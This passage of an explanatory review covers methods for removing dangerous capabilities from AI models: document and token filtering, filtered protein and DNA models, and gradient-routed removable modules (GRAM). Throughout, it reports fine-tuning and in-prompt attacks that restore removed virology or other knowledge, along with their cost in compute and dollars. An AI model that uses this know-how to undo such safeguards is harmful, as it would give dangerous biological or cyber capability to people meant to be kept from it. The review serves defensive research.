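The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden. On multiple choice they score nine or ten points above guessing, which could reflect leftover knowledge or a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions. The higher general average in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably isn't a benefit of filtering.

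The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long. Earlier post-training methods had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

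Filtering failed when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the dangerous papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

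How much this failure matters depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can look up the answer gains little from a model that repeats it. That seems right for single facts, but less so for a long task that draws on many papers. They also see a use for the weakness, since a provider could host one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for trusted users. Those users would then have their own tier without a second model.

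They also tried training models on false information about the forget domain. This didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models better at guessing.

### Removing words instead of documents

If a web page about farming contains two sentences on a disease, a document filter must either keep them or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while retaining other knowledge, of which biology was the closest to medicine. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the text but training skips them, so the model sees them as context without learning to predict them. The other version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

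The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The effect of filtering was measured by how much less training computation an unfiltered model would need to perform equally poorly on medical text. For the largest model, replacing individual words was equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one output the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

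Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with replaced words needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The 7,000-fold effect did not make the model 7,000 times harder to retrain, presumably because a few hundred million tokens of concentrated medical text teach the subject far more efficiently than scattered mentions on the web do. Document filtering also had a much smaller advantage here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested how well models answered questions instead of how well they predicted text. The size of filtering's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the filter and the test.

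After the same refusal training, the model trained on text with replaced words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. That is the opposite of one worry about filtering, that a model which knows nothing about a subject can't recognise when to refuse. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused medical and ordinary questions at nearly the same rate. Neither kind of filtering left models good at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a provider couldn't expect such a model to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

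### Protein models and nested filters

Biological models offer a cleaner test because databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the developer doesn't have to guess what a document is about. A protein language model trains on chains of amino acids instead of words and learns to fill in missing ones. Researchers use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used open-weight family.

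They defined nested sets of viral proteins, which they call tiers. These tiers are sets of training data, unlike the capability tiers of a service. Each filter removes everything the narrower ones remove, and more.

| Filter | What it removes | Entries removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
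| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Two narrower sets, the pathogens on official control lists and influenza A, served only for testing.

The filter's effect on viral proteins grew with every increase in model size. The tier 1 filter raised the models' average error in predicting viral amino acids by 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters, 0.074 at 150 million and 0.173 at 3 billion. (A nat is a unit of surprise like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.) An increase of 0.173 nats lowers the typical probability the model gives the right amino acid by about 16%. The filtered models still improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models never differed by more than 0.008 nats.

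The ability to predict the effects of mutations followed the same pattern. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered versions on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Below 650 million parameters, the filter had no clear effect on this task because even the unfiltered models were poor at it.

The effect varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the added prediction error in the 3-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, so their accuracy had the most room to fall there. For mutations, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a decline only in retroviruses. The correlation for influenza's family was only 0.018 lower across nine sets of laboratory measurements. A developer who reported only the average would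 mislead readers about how well the filter worked for influenza.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of biological models already rely on this safeguard. Arc Institute's retrospective, *Evo 2*, describes training the open-weight DNA model Evo 2 on genomes from all domains of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

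In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo Evo 2's filter. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a score of 4 is equivalent to random guessing. On 12 viruses the model had never encountered, its perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. On the 110 training genomes, perplexity fell to 2.16, so the model learned those sequences far better than it learned anything general about viruses.

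The second test measured how well the models identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The retrained model scored 0.59, against 0.8 for a specialised program, while the original Evo 2 did no better than chance. This is a weak recovery, though Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretches of DNA that the model could process, which may have held it back. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability returned. A second study of Evo 2, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), found that retraining carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses in the retraining data, but with much more difficulty to distant ones.

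### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues did have unfiltered models for comparison, so they could measure recovery properly. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and recorded how much computation each one needed to match its unfiltered counterpart. The largest model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The range is wide because they scored that model at only four points during fine-tuning.

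An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that fine-tuning uses 34% of this, so one chip gets through

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour,

or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At a rental price of 4 dollars an hour, the bill comes to between 47 and 79 dollars before rounding the hours. The same conversion gives the cost for the smaller models, all with the broadest filter.

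| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins (nats) | Computation to recover (exaFLOPs) | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.007 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 | 47–79 |

The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* has a similar cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes 6 × 6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 305 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. That takes about 10 hours on one H100 and costs 42 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about 50 dollars from the running time that O'Brien and colleagues recorded. The attack used about 0.04% as much computation as training the model, and building the filter took 15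 to 20 times as much computation as the attack.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard known, even though it costs only 50 dollars to undo, because the alternatives are very weak. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost 50 dollars, a post-training method that fails after 300 steps costs about 1.50 dollars to undo. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Counting steps is a reasonable way to compare safeguards, but a poor measure of how much trouble an attacker will have.

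These prices cover computation only, and the attacker also needs data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the harder part for language models. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, so they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to produce good fine-tuning material. Material on real weapons work would probably be even harder to assemble, although nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it. Data is hardly an obstacle for the protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore include no cost for finding them.

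The remaining obstacle to restoring a dangerous capability is the expertise needed to fine-tune a model, which some people who would like to do this lack today. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI systems that write and run code could help them. It concludes that filtering slows or deters an attacker who can get the data but doesn't block one.

The best protection therefore probably comes from filtering subjects where good data is scarce. The protein experiments give some support for restricting data as well as models. At 650 million parameters, filtering mostly affected the removed virus families, so the models needed data on a family to become good at it. But some ability did transfer from other data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original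 gap in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same measurements and stayed ahead.

### Larger models

The largest filtered models of known size with an unfiltered counterpart are the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Both studies that varied model size found that filtering had more effect on larger models, but this trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. Labelling the data is also harder for a developer at the frontier, because Rathi and Radford labelled theirs using models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a frontier developer has no such model.

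It's also unclear how the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a capability changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Very roughly, a protein model a thousand times larger than their biggest would cost 47,000 to 79,000 dollars to restore if it needed the same number of tokens, and more if the number needed keeps rising with size. Even then, a well-funded group could probably afford the computation, so data and expertise would still matter.

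None of these experiments tested removing a practical skill such as hacking, which the developer Moonshot has tried to remove from its commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Hacking probably falls between precise knowledge and general tendencies, since a model can rebuild part of it from general programming skill.

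Easy recovery does help a provider that wants to sell tiers. The provider already has the removed data, so it can train the filtered model for the public and then add the missing subject to a copy for vetted users. Rathi and Radford expect this to be much more efficient than a second pretraining run. In the protein models it worked almost perfectly, with a slight loss on non-viral proteins. But every combination of subjects would need its own copy and its own round of training, which gradient-routed modules are meant to avoid.

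## Training experiments: one model with removable modules

Filtering needs a separate pretraining run for every capability profile, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The alternative is to train one model on all the data and control which parameters learn from which texts, so that the developer can later switch off the parameters that learned virology, for example.

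### Deciding which parameters learn

In each step of ordinary training, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of texts, and backpropagation then computes the gradient, a set of corrections to the model's parameters that would slightly improve those predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, where a value of 1 lets a correction through and 0 blocks it. The whole model still helps to predict a virology paper, for example, but training on that paper changes only the parameters the developer has chosen.

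Researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added new neurons to some layers, trained the model so that forest stories mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. A little fine-tuning on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When every forest story was labeled, a model trained without those stories was the hardest to retrain on them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the forest capability than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

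Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned to predict labelled forest stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones. This leaves fewer errors for the other parameters to correct, so those parameters learn little about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too.

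A test closer to the real problem used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss, which is the average prediction error in nats, by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by only 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers. After brief fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on the papers, so the method had removed some virology, though crudely.

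### When the labels miss something

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks corrections partway through backpropagation, which distorts the corrections that other parameters receive. Selective masking calculates all the corrections normally and then discards those for parameters that shouldn't learn from the text. On some of the text known to be harmless, training also sets the reserved parameters to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The model trains normally on text with an uncertain label.

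The first experiment trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other) and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text and measured how much the model still learned from it outside the reserved parts, which they call leakage. Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the masked model does after the reserved parts are deleted, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the masked model trained on.

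With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model read 144 million unlabelled tokens and became about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. Leakage in the masked model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

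Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, so a second experiment tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and articles on medicine or chemistry contained some unlabelled biology. Shilov and colleagues compared masking to two filters. The narrow filter dropped only biology articles, and the wide one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers measured each method's effect as a compute penalty, the share of training computation an ordinary model could skip and still perform as well as the model trained with that method.

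| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the wide filter did. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the same amount of computation was used to train them on the remaining articles.

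The masked model took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, the same as the wide-filter model. The narrow-filter model took 325, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU took 50. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. It relearned biology faster at first than a narrow-filter model with the same level of general knowledge, and then the two converged. The researchers infer that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

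In the same experiment, the model before deletion, which would be sold to vetted users, was very poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because only a small group of parameters had been free to learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues then reserved four times as many neurons and let biology text change some shared parameters too. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but it also made the public version less safe by reducing the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

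### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues combined these ideas in gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which makes this compromise adjustable and supports several subjects at once. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large bank of neurons called an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), where much of the model's factual knowledge seems to lie. GRAM keeps one large MLP as the core and adds a small MLP, called an auxiliary module, for each optional subject. The output of the combined block is

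*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>), summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

Here *h*<sub>in</sub> is the list of numbers that enters the block, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, and *E*<sub>2</sub> to *E*<sub>*N*</sub> are the modules. Each *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. If *E*<sub>2</sub> is the virology module and *E*<sub>3</sub> is the cybersecurity module, a model for vaccine researchers computes *E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>), and the public model computes only *E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>).

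During training, the label on each batch determines which parts of the model take part.

- **An auxiliary batch**, for example of virology papers, goes through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it. The shared parameters, which include the core MLP and the attention heads, learn from it only with probability *p*<sub>as</sub>, the "auxiliary spread".
- **A core batch** of general text goes through the core, and the shared parameters always learn from it. With probability *p*<sub>cr</sub>, the "core robustness", one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.

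Modules that take no part in a batch stay unchanged. Separation is cleanest when *p*<sub>as</sub> is 0, because the shared parameters never learn directly from virology papers, whereas at 1 they learn from every one, and switching off the module later is much less effective. The purpose of *p*<sub>cr</sub> is to keep general performance stable whether modules are on or off.

To serve a capability profile, the provider sets the switches for the permitted subjects to 1 and the others to 0, and no prompt can change them. For an open-weight release, the provider can delete the unwanted modules from the weights file. A hosted service that keeps every module on its servers relies on its software to set the switches correctly for each customer, so a configuration error could give the public a module meant for vetted users.

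Modules can also be partly switched on. When Roland and colleagues raised one module's weight gradually from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, while general performance stayed flat. A provider could in principle offer partial access this way, though nobody has worked out how much virology capability would be safe.

### The compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, as a baseline, and record how its loss on each subject falls. The compute ratio shows how far into its training the baseline was when it performed as well as the model under test:

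CR(*M*, *D*) = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(*ℓ*<sub>*M*</sub>) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(*ℓ*<sub>BL</sub>)

*D* is the subject, *ℓ*<sub>*M*</sub> is the tested model's loss on it, and *ℓ*<sub>BL</sub> is the baseline's final loss. The function *L*(*s*) gives the baseline's loss after *s* training steps, so its inverse *L*<sup>−1</sup> gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss. The researchers fit a curve of the form *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*α*</sup> to about 100 measurements per run.

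In an invented example, *A* = 6.73, *s*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and *α* = 0.1. After 20,000 steps, the baseline's loss on virology papers is 2.50. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.68. The baseline reaches that loss at step (6.73/2.68)<sup>10</sup>, or about 10,000, so the compute ratio is 10,000/20,000 = 0.5.

The ratio magnifies small differences in loss. A rise in loss from 2.50 to 2.68 lowers the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token by only about 16%, but halves the ratio. A model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The baseline had already learned a good deal by then, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean the model has lost half its knowledge of virology.

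Roland and colleagues report an average core ratio for general text, an average retain ratio for the subjects a profile keeps, and an average forget ratio for the subjects it removes. An ideal model would have core and retain ratios of at least 1 and a forget ratio of 0.

### Stories about aliens and deadlines

The first GRAM models had 26 million parameters and were trained on 2 million synthetic stories for children, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics each had a removable module: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. With all four modules off, GRAM almost matched a model trained without those topics.

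| Topic removed | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

One test story opens with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. He meets a small alien with big, round eyes when the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. Neither method of removing the stories about bygone eras had much effect, probably because a model can learn most of what those stories require from the other 44 topics.

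Roland and colleagues also used these small models to tune the two probabilities. As *p*<sub>as</sub> rose from 0 to 1, the retain ratio improved from 0.88 to 1.04, but the forget ratio also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. With *p*<sub>cr</sub> at 0, the core ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module was switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. With *p*<sub>cr</sub> at 1, the core came to depend on having a module switched on, and its ratio was only 0.79 without one. They recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for *p*<sub>as</sub> and 0.2 to 0.5 for *p*<sub>cr</sub>.

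The number of topics mattered less. When the researchers increased it from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of optional text fixed, the core ratio stayed at about 0.88 and the retain ratio at about 0.9, but removal became slightly less effective.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. The optional subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that differences would reflect subject rather than format. With *p*<sub>as</sub> set to 0.5, the shared parameters learned directly from about half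 the batches on optional subjects.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other ways to produce several profiles without a full training run for each. Two are forms of model branching, in which the developer trains a base model on filtered data and then fine-tunes it on each optional subject. The simpler form fine-tunes a separate copy of the whole model for each subject. The other freezes the base model and gives each subject its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added parameters that modifies the model's large tables of weights. The third method, MaxEnt, takes a model trained on everything and fine-tunes it to make its predictions on the unwanted subjects as uncertain as possible.

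Roland and colleagues tested five profiles, one with no optional subject and four with a single subject each. The results below are averages over the five.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after the recovery test | Training cost | Models to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
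| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 | 5 |

GRAM produced all five profiles with a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed, and it removed nearly as much capability. It also did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues think that training on all four optional subjects helped with each one, though they also trained GRAM on these subjects three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply.

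MaxEnt had the lowest forget ratio before the recovery test, which restored most of what it had suppressed. GRAM resisted recovery far better, but not quite as well as filtering. Its ratio after recovery was 0.63 ± 0.02, against 0.58 ± 0.01 for filtering, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. GRAM therefore narrowly misses the strictest standard for absence, which is that the skill is no easier to restore than in a filtered model. This is likely because the shared parameters were trained on half the dangerous batches.

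The average forget ratio also conceals large differences between subjects. In the profile that kept only virology, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Without Lisp, the average would rise from 0.49 to about 0.70, so Lisp accounts for much of the apparent success. With its cybersecurity module off, the model predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training. The adapter model had similar ratios (0.10, 0.60 and 0.72) although its base had not been trained on any of this material, so most of the remaining ability must have come from general text rather than a fault in GRAM.

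### Modules or adapters?

Adapters did about as well as GRAM in this comparison, and slightly better at removal. They are also simpler. The base model is an ordinary filtered model, so a developer can argue that it lacks knowledge of a subject because it was never trained on the data, whereas GRAM's core has usually been trained on some of it. The form of the removable part hardly mattered in an experiment with 100-million-parameter models, where small MLPs and low-rank adapters gave much the same results when trained the same way.

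Adapters had an advantage here, however, because each subject had little data and the training made only one pass over it. A low-rank adapter may not have enough capacity for the much larger body of virology or security text that a commercial developer would use. Separate fine-tuned copies avoid this limit and removed about as much capability in the main experiment, but the provider must store and run a whole model for each profile, including those with few users.

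An older design, DEMix, shows why a shared core matters. It gives each subject its own module of equal size and has no core that is always on. In the story models, its core ratio was 0.25 and its retain ratio was 0.18, because each module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories.

### Sixteen profiles, six of them tested

The main experiment had five datasets, one core and four optional. The core is always on, and each of the four modules can be on or off. One training run therefore yields 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 profiles, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

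This saving is real only if the modules work together, but GRAM never trains with more than one switched on. Roland and colleagues tested the hardest case by switching on all four.

| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | Adapters, virology only | Adapters, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | off | 0.95 | off | 0.79 |
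| Nuclear physics | off | 0.96 | off | 0.83 |
| Lisp | off | 0.84 | off | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules combined much better than the adapters, although the researchers don't yet know why. Because of the small drop on general text, the most trusted customers would get a slightly worse general model than the public does. This test of all four modules together and the five profiles in the main experiment cover six of the sixteen possible combinations. Roland and colleagues report no results for the six pairs and four triples, including the combination of virology and cybersecurity that a government testing institute might want. Results for these would probably fall between those for the cases tested, but a provider would have to check each combination before selling it.

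### Half the labels missing

GRAM's clearest advantage appears when the labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. For unlabelled text, GRAM switches on every module and lets all the parameters learn, in the hope that the relevant module will absorb the material. Filtering and adapters have to treat unlabelled text as general text, so their core learns any virology in that text.

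With all modules off, GRAM's forget ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. But it did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 while the others scored 0.99. This agrees with the leakage results of Shilov and colleagues.

GRAM's lead over filtering shrank in the recovery test, where its ratio rose to 0.76 while filtering's stayed at 0.85. The filtered model with missing labels had less to relearn because it had already trained on half the dangerous text. In another experiment, the ratio of a fully filtered model of the same size rose by about as much as GRAM's, from 0.50 to 0.66, so GRAM's rise doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge of the subjects was merely hidden.

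The labels in this test were also missing at random. A real classifier catches obvious papers and misses unusual ones, so the missed papers may be too different from the labelled ones for a module to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment, which had natural labelling errors, is the best evidence so far that absorption can work despite them.

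### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes and increased the data in proportion, from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion. The ratios below are for the profile that keeps virology, so they are averages over the other three subjects. The last column, calculated from the published data sizes, compares the 524,288 tokens used to retrain each model with the amount of text on one subject in its original training data.

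| Parameters | Forget, filtering | Forget, GRAM | After recovery, filtering | After recovery, GRAM | Recovery data as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and as models got larger, removal became more effective relative to the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, while a large model also learns subject-specific knowledge. But the larger baselines are more capable, and even after removal the larger models were better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so the trend doesn't show that larger models are safer.

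The growing resistance to recovery is less impressive than it looks because the recovery data stayed the same while the original data grew a hundredfold. This made the attacker weaker in relative terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker's budget was also small in absolute terms. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many tokens. At the prices given earlier for protein models, even the longest recovery run Roland and colleagues allowed, 200 passes over the data, would cost about 10 dollars on the 5-billion-parameter model.

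The models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters had only one run each, so nobody knows how much their results would vary between runs. The largest GRAM model also had a retain ratio of 1.51 for virology, far off the trend. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. The old procedure had weakened the modules, and they had compensated by training on more text about the optional subjects. They fixed the procedure for the largest model but kept the extra text. The forget ratio was probably unaffected, because in a comparison at 200 million parameters the change moved it only from 0.70 to 0.69.

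### What a forget ratio leaves open

A forget ratio of 0.42, though well above zero, doesn't by itself show how much dangerous skill remains. Much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which any good language model can predict. In a few example sentences, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly worsened the prediction of specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission". A model could therefore lack the dangerous knowledge despite a fairly high ratio. A single dangerous procedure can also make up so little of the text that a model could retain it and still have a low ratio.

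Only testing the models on actual tasks could settle this, and neither Roland and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues did so. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. The gap between prediction and ability is especially wide for cybersecurity, because the module learned from research papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography. How well a model predicts such papers is weak evidence of whether it can write a working exploit.

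The experiments also stopped after pretraining. A commercial model then goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests, and usually reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether these stages would strengthen or erode the separation. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks seems the greater worry, since it could teach the core to find and fix software flaws without any text labelled as cybersecurity.

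Overlap between subjects limits every method here. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one capability may necessarily harm others connected to it. They hope only that routing will offer a better compromise than filtering. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes a more systematic way to study this overlap. Applying selective gradient masking for a varying share of training steps produces models in which biology is separated from other knowledge to different degrees.

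Switching off a GRAM module doesn't stop a model from working out or looking up the missing information, and neither does filtering. In a discussion of GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues respond that an attacker who has to supply large amounts of virology in the prompt needs more computation, and that the provider of a hosted model can watch for such prompts.

### Later work and use by developers

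Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says that the method hasn't been used in any production model and that "we're not sure it ever will be". One obstacle is that the method complicates the most expensive stage of development. Developers would also have to choose the subjects for the modules before pretraining, because the core will already have learned any subject they later recognise as dangerous.

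Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a related method at about the same time, mainly for removing copyrighted or private documents. They argue that giving every source its own module would need far too many parameters, so their model has a shared pool of 8,000 removable neurons in each layer, and each source uses its own random selection of 100. They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's neurons removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles shared, much as retraining without the article did.

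That behaviour suits a copyright claim but could be wrong for virology. If each paper were a separate source, a dangerous technique described in fifty papers would count as shared knowledge and survive the removal of any one of them. To remove it, the developer would have to treat the whole field as one source. The method also doesn't stop the shared neurons from learning from dangerous text, whereas GRAM partly does. It relies on the removable neurons to learn source-specific facts first.

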